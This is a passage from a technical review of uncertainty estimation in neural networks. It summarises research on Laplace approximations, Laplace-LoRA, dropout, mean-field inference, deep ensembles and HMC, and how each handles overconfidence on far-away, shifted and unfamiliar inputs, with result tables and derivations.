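For each of four datasets, Kristiadi and colleagues compared a plain network with the same network after applying a last-layer Laplace approximation. They made far-away inputs by multiplying images of uniform noise by 2,000, without clipping the values to the valid pixel range. The first two numerical columns below show mean confidence, and the last shows AUROC, in percent, against one set of ordinary unfamiliar images.

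| Training data | Own test images | Scaled noise | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 → 98.4 | 100.0 → 99.9 | 97.4 → 98.2 (clothing) |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1 → 92.8 | 98.7 → 17.4 | 95.8 → 96.4 (house numbers) |
| SVHN | 98.5 → 93.2 | 98.7 → 27.5 | 95.4 → 97.2 (CIFAR-10) |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2 → 74.6 | 99.5 → 5.9 | 78.8 → 80.4 (house numbers) |

On three of the datasets, confidence on scaled noise drops sharply. The plain CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 10.9% on this noise, so it was usually more confident on noise than on real photographs. Last-layer Laplace raised the AUROC to 100%.

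On MNIST, confidence on the noise fell by only 0.1 points, so the cap can be too high to help. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that the posterior variances were too small, perhaps because of the network's architecture and training. A Laplace approximation over all layers, which kept correlations between weights within each layer, did much better on MNIST, lowering confidence on the noise to 55.6%. On CIFAR-10, though, the same method left confidence at 61.8%, far above the last-layer version's 17.4%. The theorem guarantees a limit below 1 in the two-class case, but one has to measure that limit for each network.

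The results on house numbers are more relevant to practice. The CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on these images fell from 62.5% to 45.9%, a real improvement in its probabilities. But AUROC, which measures how well the network ranks known images above unfamiliar ones, barely changed.

This is partly because last-layer Laplace ignores epistemic uncertainty about the features, as the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out. It therefore cannot separate unfamiliar images from known ones when their features overlap. The review also notes that a Gaussian has a single peak, whereas a posterior may have several. Using a Gaussian over all the layers did not help on house numbers, where the all-layer method just described had an AUROC of 94.8%, slightly below the plain network's 95.8%.

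### Tuning on noise and losing confidence on familiar data

The choice of prior variance made the noise tests easier. Researchers usually choose the variance that maximises the probability the network gives to the correct labels of held-out data. These data lie close to the training data, so Kristiadi and colleagues also tuned the variance to produce widely spread predictions on images of uniform noise. They then tested the networks on the same kind of noise, multiplied by a large number. The comparison with house numbers is fairer because they were not used to tune the CIFAR-10 network.

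A wider posterior also lowers confidence on familiar images, sometimes by a lot. For their two-class tests, Kristiadi and colleagues used the pair of CIFAR-10 classes that the network confused most often, and they multiplied the noise by 100. Confidence on the noise fell from 98.9% to 50.6%, close to the ideal 50%, but confidence on the two classes' test images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%.

Losing some confidence is an improvement if the network was overconfident. The sequel described below gives mean confidence and accuracy for comparable ten-class networks. The plain CIFAR-10 network had a confidence of 97.0% and an accuracy of 94.3%. Last-layer Laplace lowered its confidence to 93.4%, slightly below its accuracy. On house numbers, the same method lowered confidence too far, from 98.5% to 92.4%, while accuracy was 97.0%.

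### From quadratic to cubic variance

*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) aims to remove the remaining overconfidence. The mean logit grows in proportion to the distance $\alpha$ and the variance in proportion to $\alpha^2$, which is exactly the rate at which the two balance. If the variance grew faster than $\alpha^2$, it would eventually outweigh the mean and the prediction would approach uniform.

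They traced the quadratic growth to the network's finite number of ReLU features. Imagine placing ReLUs evenly along a line, so that the one at position $c$ outputs $x - c$ when $x$ is greater than $c$ and zero otherwise. Give each an independent random weight with mean zero. With a finite number of ReLUs, all of them are on beyond the last position, and from there the variance grows quadratically. With an endless supply, more of them turn on as $x$ increases. The variance at $x$ is then proportional to

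$$\int_0^x (x - c)^2 \, dc = \frac{x^3}{3}.$$

The result is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The method adds a mirrored copy for negative $x$, averages the variance over all the input dimensions, and adds the resulting random function to each logit. The logit's mean stays the same, but its variance now grows cubically, so $z$ in the probit formula shrinks in proportion to $\alpha / \sqrt{\alpha^3} = 1/\sqrt{\alpha}$. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence then tends to $1/K$ for any number of classes $K$, under the probit approximation and the linear approximation in the weights.

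Confidence can fall slowly. For the single weight with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, with an added variance of $0.01x^3$, confidence rises from 84% at $x = 1$ to 95% at $x = 10$, then falls to 91% at 100, 72% at 1,000 and 58% at 10,000. A larger added variance would bring the fall closer to the data.

The added variance is almost zero near the origin. If the inputs are centred and scaled so that the training data lie there, the Gaussian process hardly affects familiar inputs and can be added to a trained Bayesian network without retraining. But it also does little for unfamiliar images with ordinary pixel values, which also lie near the origin. An image close to the training data in pixels may be far from it in the network's hidden layers, so Kristiadi and colleagues added the same kind of random function to those layers too.

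### How well the cubic variance works

On noise multiplied by 2,000, the extension reduced the confidence of an all-layer Laplace network trained on CIFAR-10 from 64.5% to 29.9%, and that of the house-number network from 63.4% to 27.5%. The ideal is 10%, but most of the remaining gap probably comes from averaging only ten samples. When the variance is huge, each sample puts almost all its probability on one random class. With ten samples and ten equally likely classes, the most common class has an expected share of 27.5%.

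The extension also fixed the MNIST failure. On uniform noise with ordinary pixel values, it lowered the confidence of last-layer Laplace from 95.7% to 15.1%.

Kristiadi and colleagues tuned the scale of the added variance in two ways. One used only held-out familiar images, and the other also used blurred noise images, with near-uniform predictions as the target. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10. Accuracy was about 94% on clean images and 74% on corrupted ones for all four methods, so mean confidence should match those values. The last three columns give FPR95, where lower is better.

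| Method | Confidence, clean | Confidence, corrupted | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 97.0% | 88.7% | 29.3% | 61.5% | 45.3% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 93.4% | 80.0% | 24.8% | 58.2% | 34.7% |
| With extension, tuned on familiar images | 93.1% | 79.6% | 25.1% | 58.2% | 34.5% |
| With extension, tuned on noise too | 85.9% | 71.7% | 23.3% | 54.7% | 16.4% |

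Last-layer Laplace gave most of the improvement under covariate shift, cutting the excess confidence on corrupted images from about 15 points to 6. When tuned only on familiar images, the extension added almost nothing on CIFAR-10. Tuning it on noise as well helped a lot with greyscale photographs of clothing, which look unlike CIFAR-10. It helped much less with CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10. The AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 87.0%, compared with 87.3% for the plain network.

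This tuning also made the network underconfident on clean images, with 85.9% confidence and 94.3% accuracy. Kristiadi and colleagues attribute the trade-off to having only one adjustable number per layer, which cannot produce both high variance on unfamiliar inputs and low variance on training data close to them. They recommend tuning on familiar images when calibration on those images matters more.

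*Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), a later paper from the same line of work, accepts that Bayesian methods fix the problem far from the data, but reports that they often do poorly on unfamiliar inputs nearer to it. It suggests that a major cause is that Bayesian neural networks are never trained on unfamiliar inputs, whereas the best non-Bayesian detectors are. The results above fit that explanation, since the clearest gains came from tuning on noise.

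### Laplace approximations for language models

Recent work applies Laplace approximations to large pretrained models, for which a posterior over every weight would require a great deal of computation. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of parameters the posterior has to cover. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix and learns an update $\Delta W = UV$, where $U$ has only $r$ columns and $V$ has $r$ rows. For a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns and $r = 8$, the update has 16,384 trainable parameters, compared with about a million in the full matrix.

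*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes the standard method, Laplace-LoRA. It fine-tunes the model as usual, then fits a Gaussian around the learned values of $U$ and $V$. A linear approximation turns this into a Gaussian over the logits. The method then draws samples from that Gaussian and averages their softmax probabilities.

The prior variance remains a difficult choice. Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, estimate it before fine-tuning starts. If the entries of $U$ and $V$ have standard deviation $\sigma$, each entry of $UV$ has variance $\theta = r\sigma^4$. All the training examples share one update, so their errors under the pretrained model should be correlated. For examples $n$ and $m$ with errors $e_n$ and $e_m$,

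$$\mathbb{E}[e_n e_m] \approx \theta\, g_n^\top g_m,$$

where $g_n$ is the gradient of the model's output on example $n$ with respect to the update. The method chooses the $\theta$ that best fits the observed pairs of errors. This took at most 40 seconds, compared with 30 to 40 minutes for fine-tuning.

The experiments used RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on three sentiment datasets and one of news topics, with 64 to 4,096 training examples. The resulting posterior had a lower test loss than the fine-tuned weights alone in all 46 runs, and a lower ECE on average. Searching for the best prior variance on held-out data lowered the loss by a further 0.03 to 0.09. Adding a fitted temperature to the new method removed nearly all of that difference when there were at least 256 training examples. With 64, only 13 were available for fitting the temperature, and adding it made the loss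 and calibration worse.

The evidence on unfamiliar text is weaker. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues used news articles as unfamiliar inputs for the sentiment classifiers and scored each text by its epistemic uncertainty. AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.81, which in most runs was higher than with the other ways of setting the prior but is modest for such different kinds of text. They left out the fine-tuned model without a posterior because the score requires one, but they could have scored that model by its plain confidence. Without that comparison, the experiment doesn't show that the posterior improves detection.

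The Gaussian posterior was originally added to offset logits that grow with distance from the training data. RoBERTa also applies layer normalisation, so it doesn't have this problem, and any benefit has to come from better probabilities on ordinary text.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) compared Laplace with a method that learns the distribution over the weights during fine-tuning. Laplace had the lowest ECE on familiar questions and on two sets of fairly similar ones. On questions from four more distant subjects, the other method was better calibrated in computer science, law and health, and Laplace was better calibrated in engineering. The paper argues that calibration fitted after training amounts to a fixed rescaling, which becomes outdated under a large shift. Four subjects are too few to establish which method is better calibrated far from the training data. These are also tests of covariate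 shift, since every question still has a correct answer among the options.

*laplax* (2025), which presents software for Laplace approximations, reports that these approximations perform about as well as other methods on a benchmark for separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

### Small training sets

If a posterior narrows as data accumulate, it should help most when there are few training examples. Raina and Schmah (2025) tested this setting in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*. They also used a Gaussian posterior, but learned its means and variances during training instead of applying the Laplace approximation afterwards.

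The experiments used small networks trained on 500 to 5,000 MNIST digits and tested on images of clothing, Japanese characters, letters in various fonts and characters from many alphabets. Each input's score was the entropy of its predicted probabilities. The AUROC columns below are averages over the four unfamiliar datasets.

| Training images | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, Bayesian | AUROC, plain | AUROC, Bayesian |
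|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84.2% | 92.6% | 46.8% | 85.8% |
| 1,000 | 88.3% | 95.2% | 73.3% | 91.8% |
| 5,000 | 97.0% | 97.9% | 79.4% | 95.6% |

The advantage is large and shrinks as the training set grows, as expected. But with 500 images, the Bayesian network was also 8 points more accurate, so some of its lead in detection may come from being a better classifier. At 5,000 images, the accuracies were within a point and the AUROC still differed by 16 points, which is stronger evidence that the posterior itself improves detection.

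Pretraining removed most of the advantage. Raina and Schmah also trained networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, starting from weights learned on ImageNet and centring the Bayesian network's prior on those weights. The Bayesian network's average AUROC was 91.2%, compared with 90.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. A score based only on epistemic uncertainty, which had worked well on MNIST, averaged 68.7%. They attribute this to the simple Gaussian prior used for CIFAR-10, since the MNIST networks had a more flexible one, but the two experiments also differed in architecture and pretraining.

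## How do dropout, variational inference and ensembles behave on shifted data?

On corrupted images, an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, is usually better calibrated than a single network. Dropout and variational inference, which get their range of predictions from a single training run, usually help less. With all of these methods, calibration still worsens in most tests as the corruption gets stronger.

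### How each method produces a spread of predictions

Dropout switches off each unit in a network at random, with a fixed probability, at every training step. Normally it stops when training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so each pass uses a different random subset of units and gives a slightly different prediction. The final prediction is the average over many passes.

Mean-field variational inference gives every weight its own Gaussian distribution, independent of all the others. Training adjusts the means and variances of this distribution $q$ to maximise the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

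$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(D \mid w)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w) \,\|\, p(w)\big)$$

The first term is high when weights drawn from $q$ fit the training data $D$. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from the prior and stops the variances from shrinking to zero. As with other approximate posteriors, the prediction is an average over weights drawn from $q$. Treating the weights as independent keeps the method practical, because a layer with a million weights then needs two million numbers, whereas a Gaussian with all the correlations would need about 500 billion.

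A deep ensemble is a simpler method that trains the same network several times from different random starting weights and averages the predicted probabilities. Five networks take five times as much computation to train and run as one.

Averaging lowers confidence only where the predictions differ. If three of the five networks give "dog" a probability of 0.95 and the other two give "cat" 0.95 and "dog" 0.05, the average for "dog" is 0.59, whereas five identical networks would stay at 0.95.

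Separately trained networks tend to disagree more than samples from dropout or mean-field inference because they reach different solutions. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* that dropout and mean-field inference place a simple distribution around one solution. On heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, they used an entropy-based measure of epistemic uncertainty and found values of 0.176 for a deep ensemble and 0.088 for dropout.

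### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues compared these methods on images, text and online advertising records. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used 80 corrupted versions of the test images, one for each type and strength of distortion. They also rotated and shifted handwritten digits, and replaced some values in the advertising records with random ones. Their ensembles had ten networks, and their image classifiers were ResNets with 20 layers for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet.

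Accuracy fell as the corruption grew, and every method's calibration worsened. The methods had similarly low calibration errors under mild corruption, but the ensembles had the lowest under stronger corruption. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE across the 80 corrupted versions.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
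|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling reduced the median error by over 60% but the upper-quartile error by less than 40%. Dropout and the ensemble had similar median errors, but the ensemble did better on the harder versions.

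An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as a single network, which might explain its advantage. To check, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the single networks. The wider networks were no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. Ensembles of five gave most of the benefit, although larger ones still helped a little.

Mean-field inference was hard to train. For CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues had to remove batch normalisation and apply the method to only one layer in each block, and they could not get it to work well on ImageNet. On digits, it had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images but the best Brier score under strong shifts. On the advertising data, its ECE was 0.254, against a median of 0.097 for the plain network. Ovadia and colleagues warn that the ranking of methods on digits does not carry over to other datasets.

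Applying dropout or mean-field inference to the last layer alone did not improve calibration on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The median ECE was 0.136 with dropout and 0.135 with mean-field inference, slightly worse than the plain network's 0.127. Last-layer Laplace approximations did reduce overconfidence on such images, so estimating uncertainty in the last layer can help, depending on the method.

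The advertising data are also an exception to the ensembles' lead. The ensemble's median ECE there was 0.100, no better than the plain network's, while dropout had 0.085 and temperature scaling 0.113. The ensemble still had the best median Brier score, which also depends on how well the predictions separate the two outcomes.

Ensembles did not solve the problem of unknown classes either. In a test on DNA sequences, classifiers trained on ten classes of bacteria also received sequences from 60 others. The ensemble did best, but fewer than 65% of its predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

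### Later tests and newer architectures

Zamyatin and colleagues repeated part of the benchmark with ResNet-18. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 images, both clean and at the strongest corruption level. The last column gives the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images from house numbers.

| Method | ECE, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.034 | 55.8% | 0.323 | 89.3% |
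| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 88.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 57.5% | 0.206 | 92.4% |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.032 | 54.7% | 0.308 | 88.8% |

The ranking matches the 2019 results, but the ensemble's remaining calibration error is large. The ensemble was right 57.5% of the time, and if the calibration error is all overconfidence, its mean confidence was about 78%. Its ECE on clean images, 0.007, did not predict this miscalibration.

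BatchEnsemble is meant to give the same benefit with less compute and memory. Its members share one set of weights, and each member rescales the inputs and outputs of every layer by its own learned factors. In these tests the members were nearly identical, so averaging their predictions changed little. Zamyatin and colleagues note that earlier, more favourable results came from larger networks and longer training.

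Suteu and Şerban (2026) describe a more general limit in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*. Ensemble members that share feature detectors can differ in how much weight they give a feature, but not in which features they learn. Their method adds a training penalty that makes members rely on different features. They report that it stays well calibrated on corrupted inputs but is weaker at detecting unfamiliar ones.

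*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive recent test. It covers 420 models, including transformers and modern convolutional networks, trained for eight tasks. The natural shifts included new hospital scanners, different staining of tissue samples and wildlife cameras in new places. Ensembles of three models were better calibrated than their members on both familiar and shifted images, and ensembles of models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones did best.

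Fitting a temperature to each model before averaging their predictions gave better calibration on shifted images, while fitting one after averaging often gave better calibration on familiar images. A plausible explanation is that averaging well-calibrated models tends to produce an underconfident ensemble, because the ensemble is usually more accurate than its members but never more confident than they are on average. This underconfidence offsets some of the overconfidence that a shift causes, and fitting the temperature after averaging removes it.

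Roschewitz and colleagues also added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the data used to fit the temperature. This improved single models on shifted images but often made ensembles worse. The reason may be the same, since the textures raise the temperature and averaging then lowers confidence further.

Even strong ensembles lose accuracy as images deteriorate. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) tested a deep ensemble on corrupted ImageNet photographs. From the weakest to the strongest corruption, its accuracy fell from 73.1% to 36.0% and its Brier score doubled from 0.38 to 0.76. The paper's more efficient alternative, which combines pruned parts of transformers, had a similar Brier score throughout.

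Other tests show smaller or less consistent benefits. In *Beyond Accuracy*, ensembles of satellite-image classifiers reduced calibration error under simulated cloud, but much of it remained. Using a Gaussian process fitted by variational inference as the final layer roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) examined models that classify every pixel of a street scene. Averaging several models improved segmentation under noise, blur and fog, but its effect on calibration depended on how the models were combined and how calibration was measured.

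Temperature scaling can also worsen the calibration of newer models. *Beyond Overconfidence* reports that temperature scaling raised the ECE of EVA, a pretrained transformer, by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth. EVA was underconfident on clean images, so the fitted temperature presumably raised its confidence, making it too high on corrupted images.

The same study suggests that the robustness of newer models depends on their training data. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on photographs of skin lesions, calibration error rose with corruption, as it had in older networks. They attribute the earlier robustness to pretraining on a very large number of images similar to the test images.

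### Inputs far outside the training range

Averaging several ReLU networks does not remove asymptotic overconfidence. If they all predict the same class far from the training data, their average confidence approaches 1 too.

In *Trust Issues* (2020), Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà trained models to predict deaths in intensive care using 588 features from hospital records, then multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. For most methods, including dropout and ordinary ensembles, the AUROC for detecting the altered records fell as the factor grew, to well below 50%, which means these models were more certain about the altered records than about the real ones.

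Mean-field inference was one of the exceptions, which fits the earlier result that a Gaussian posterior caps confidence far from the data. But it predicted deaths poorly, with an AUROC of 0.628 on one of the two hospital datasets, against 0.847 for an ordinary network. None of the methods reliably detected realistic groups of unfamiliar patients, such as those with a diagnosis missing from the training data. Only newborns, whose records differed most from the rest, were easy to detect.

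Regression models have similar problems. In *From Overfitting to Reliability*, Amirkhanian and Huber (2025) rescaled or shifted the inputs of six datasets and measured the percentage change in test loss. The average change ranged from 283% to 2,709% with variational inference, and from 7% to over a million percent with dropout.

### Between two clusters of data

An unfamiliar input can also lie between groups of training examples. Suppose a network learns to predict a number $y$ from a measurement $x$, and all its training data have $x$ near −1 or 1. The network should be more uncertain at 0, where it has no data, than near −1 or 1. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that this is nearly impossible for some networks with dropout or mean-field inference.

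The theorems concern fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a single numerical output. Let $V(x)$ be the variance of the output at $x$, and let $r$ be a point on the line between $p$ and $q$. With dropout on the hidden units but not on the inputs, $V$ is convex, so

$$V(r) \leq \max\big(V(p), V(q)\big).$$

With mean-field inference, the bound is slightly looser:

$$V(r) \leq V(p) + V(q).$$

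It holds when the line passes through the origin and $r$ is closer to the origin than both $p$ and $q$. It also holds when the line crosses a coordinate plane at right angles and $r$ is closer to that plane than both $p$ and $q$.

In the example, suppose the standard deviation of the output is 0.1 at both −1 and 1. At 0, it can be at most 0.1 with dropout and $\sqrt{0.02}$, or about 0.14, with mean-field inference. Changing the prior or the optimiser cannot raise these bounds, because they hold for every distribution in the two families.

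The cause is the independence of the output weights. For fixed first-layer weights, the output is a sum of ReLU units $\psi(a_i(x))$ multiplied by random weights $w_i$, plus an offset $b$. Because the weights are independent, their variances simply add:

$$V(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(w_i)\, \psi(a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}(b).$$

Each squared ReLU is zero up to some point and then curves upwards, so it is convex. A sum of convex functions is also convex, which completes the proof for dropout. In mean-field inference the first-layer weights are random too, which adds a term that is not convex but is limited enough to give the second bound.

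Correlated weights can avoid the problem. For example, three units that output $\psi(x+1)$, $\psi(x)$ and $\psi(x-1)$ can have the weights $w$, $-2w$ and $w$, where $w$ has mean 0 and variance 1. Their weighted sum is $w$ times a tent function that rises from zero at $x=-1$ to a peak at $x=0$ and returns to zero at $x=1$. The table compares the variance of this sum with the variance it would have if the weights were independent but had the same individual variances of 1, 4 and 1.

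| $x$ | Correlated weights | Independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 |

With correlated weights, the predictions have low variance at both clusters and high variance between them. Without the correlations, nothing cancels at 1, and the variance keeps growing. The theorems do not cover deep ensembles, because the weights within each trained network have adapted to one another and can be correlated in this way.

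Foong and colleagues checked that the limit comes from the approximations, not the networks themselves. They trained networks with 50 hidden units on two clusters of points and compared dropout and mean-field inference with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method used as a reference for the exact posterior. The reference gave much higher uncertainty between the clusters than at them, while the uncertainty from dropout and mean-field inference was about the same in both places.

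The theorem is much less informative about images. Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, points out that it covers regression, not classification, and limits the variance only along certain lines. For a general point inside a box, the mean-field bound is the sum of the variances at all the corners. A box in ten input dimensions has 1,024 corners, so the bound allows the variance inside to be up to 1,024 times the average at the corners. Images have thousands of dimensions, so the bound is useless for them.

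### Does depth remove the limit?

Foong and colleagues also proved that a second hidden layer removes the limit in principle. A wide enough network can then approximate any continuous mean and variance functions as closely as desired on any closed, bounded region of inputs.

For mean-field inference, the construction needs only two units in the second hidden layer. The first layers have almost no randomness, so one unit can follow the desired mean (shifted to stay positive) and the other the square root $s(x)$ of the desired variance. The first unit's output weight is almost exactly 1, while the second's is random with mean 0 and variance 1, so the second unit contributes a variance of $s(x)^2$. The uncertainty is therefore large between the clusters and small at them if $s(x)$ is.

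In *Liberty or Depth*, Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) proved that a wide enough mean-field network with two hidden layers can approximate the whole distribution of predictions, not only its mean and variance, if the distribution meets mild smoothness conditions. They argue that depth can replace explicit correlations between weights. For instance, the layers of a network without ReLUs multiply into a single matrix, whose entries can be correlated even when the original weights are independent, because several entries depend on the same weights.

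They also looked for this effect in small trained networks of about 1,000 weights, fitting one Gaussian with correlations and one without to samples of the exact posterior. Leaving out the correlations made the fit much worse in shallow networks, but the difference shrank quickly with depth.

Farquhar and colleagues' evidence from large networks is less clear. On ImageNet, they compared versions of SWAG, a method that fits a Gaussian to weight settings sampled during training. Accuracy was similar with and without correlations between weights, but leaving them out raised the ECE from 0.020 to 0.046 in one network and from 0.028 to 0.057 in another. They call the version without correlations marginally worse, although its ECE was at least twice as large. In a comparison of a different pair of methods, the mean-field one had the lower ECE, 0.029 against 0.080. These comparisons did not include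 shifted data.

Training may not find a good mean-field distribution even when one exists. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the distributions in their proof may have a low ELBO, the quantity that training maximises. Foong and colleagues started deep networks from weight distributions that were suitably uncertain between two clusters of data, but the uncertainty between the clusters disappeared after they trained the networks as usual. In networks trained from an ordinary start, the standard deviation between clusters was often about ten times too small, and adding layers did not help.

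In Farquhar's thesis, a mean-field network with three layers of 100 units, trained on two clusters of points from a sine curve, was clearly more uncertain between the clusters than within them, while a one-layer network was not. The three-layer network was still less uncertain than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Farquhar had also tried a range of settings for the balance between the prior and the data. Trained deep networks can therefore use some of the flexibility that depth provides, but standard training does not ensure that they do.

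Foong and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainty was useful for active learning, in which a model chooses which examples people should label next. They started with five labelled examples from a dataset on ship engines and added 50 more, chosen either by highest predicted variance or at random. For comparison, they used exact inference in an infinitely wide network, which is a Gaussian process. The table gives the root-mean-square test error. Always predicting the average would score about 1.

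| Hidden layers | Mean-field: chosen / random | Dropout: chosen / random | Exact reference: chosen / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 / 0.15 | 0.69 / 0.22 | 0.04 / 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.46 / 0.23 | 0.36 / 0.35 | 0.04 / 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.35 / 0.28 | 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.04 / 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.45 / 0.47 | 0.05 / 0.16 |

With one hidden layer, choosing training examples by the mean-field network's uncertainty was far worse than choosing them at random. The network kept selecting points at the edges of the data and chose none from whole clusters near the centre. Adding layers removed most of the harm, but the chosen examples were then barely better than random ones, whereas the exact reference cut its error by about two thirds. Farquhar objects that 55 training examples and layers of 50 units are far from the large models and datasets where people typically use mean-field inference, though the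 small scale also made an exact reference available for comparison.

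## Would the exact Bayesian posterior do better?

A Bayesian neural network can be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs for two reasons. The approximation to the posterior may be poor, leaving out weight settings that the exact posterior would include. Or the prior may give too little uncertainty far from the data, in which case exact inference would be overconfident too. In Foong and colleagues' small regression tests, the approximation caused the overconfidence. Experiments on images, in which researchers used a great deal of computation to sample the posterior, mostly suggest that the prior is the cause.

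### Sampling with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws weight settings from the posterior without assuming that it has a Gaussian or any other simple shape. It assigns each setting $w$ an energy,

$$E(w) = -\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w),$$

which is low where the posterior probability is high. One can picture a puck sliding without friction over a landscape of height $E$. In each iteration, the method gives the puck a random push, follows its path in many small steps, and proposes the end point as the next sample. With perfect simulation, the total energy (height plus motion) would stay constant. The small steps introduce errors, so if the total energy changes from $H$ to $H'$, the method accepts the end point with probability $\min(1, e^{H - H'})$ and otherwise repeats the old sample. In the long run, the puck visits every region in proportion to its posterior probability.

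Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, applied HMC to a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Each HMC step needs the gradient over the whole training set, which takes about as much compute as one epoch of ordinary training (one pass through the data), and each sample took 70,248 steps. They ran three chains of 290 samples and discarded the first 50 from each, which left 720 networks. In total, this took about as much compute as 61 million epochs, spread over 512 of Google's TPU chips.

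Nobody can prove that such a run has found the whole posterior. As a check, Izmailov and colleagues compared the variance across all three chains with the variance within each chain. The ratio should be near 1 if the chains explore the same distribution. It was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities, but very large for some individual weights. These large ratios may not matter much. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) points out that many different weight settings can represent the same function.

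### More accurate on clean images, less robust to corruption

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the corrupted column averaged over all types and strengths of corruption. The ensemble had 50 networks. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is a sampler that needs much less computation than HMC. It computes gradients on small batches, adds random noise to each step and skips HMC's acceptance check.

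| Method | Clean | Corrupted | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 18.7 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 10.5 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% | 11.5 |
| Mean-field inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 11.1 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 12.4 |

HMC was the most accurate method on clean images and gave the correct labels the highest probability. On corrupted images, it did no better than a single ordinary network, and under strong corruption it did worse. Other samplers showed a similar pattern. One variant matched HMC's predictions on corrupted images more closely than SGLD did, but its accuracy there was lower, at 76.4%.

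The results on unknown classes were better but unremarkable. With confidence as the score, HMC had an AUROC of 85.7% on CIFAR-100 images, compared with 85.3% for the ensemble. On house numbers, HMC had 88.1% and the ensemble 85.3%. Two methods designed for detection reached 96.7% and 99.1% on house numbers, so HMC missed most of the possible improvement despite using a very large amount of computation.

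### Weights that the data never determine

Izmailov and three co-authors explained the failure on corrupted images later that year. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, start with the corner pixels of MNIST digits, which are black in every training image and so have the value zero. A fully connected network multiplies each of these pixels by a weight in its first layer. Since the product is always zero, the weight has no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its posterior is exactly its prior:

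$$p(w_{\text{corner}} \mid D) = p(w_{\text{corner}}).$$

Every posterior sample therefore has a random weight there. This does no harm as long as the corners stay black, but if noise brightens them, these weights add random amounts to each sampled network's hidden units. Ordinary training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which avoids this problem by pushing any weight the data don't need towards zero.

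Suppose a hidden unit receives input from 100 such pixels, each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, and the noise raises every pixel to 0.5. The unit's input then changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging over many networks does not cancel the effect, because a ReLU passes on positive changes and blocks negative ones. A ReLU whose input was exactly zero now outputs 0.2 on average. In a linear model, the changes would cancel, and the average prediction would match that of ordinary training.

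The problem also arises with pixels that vary. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same value in training, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference between the weights, which keeps its prior distribution. In general, this happens in any direction $c$ along which all training inputs have the same projection, $\sum_j c_j x_j = c_0$. For convolutional networks, the same result applies to the small image patches that the first layer processes.

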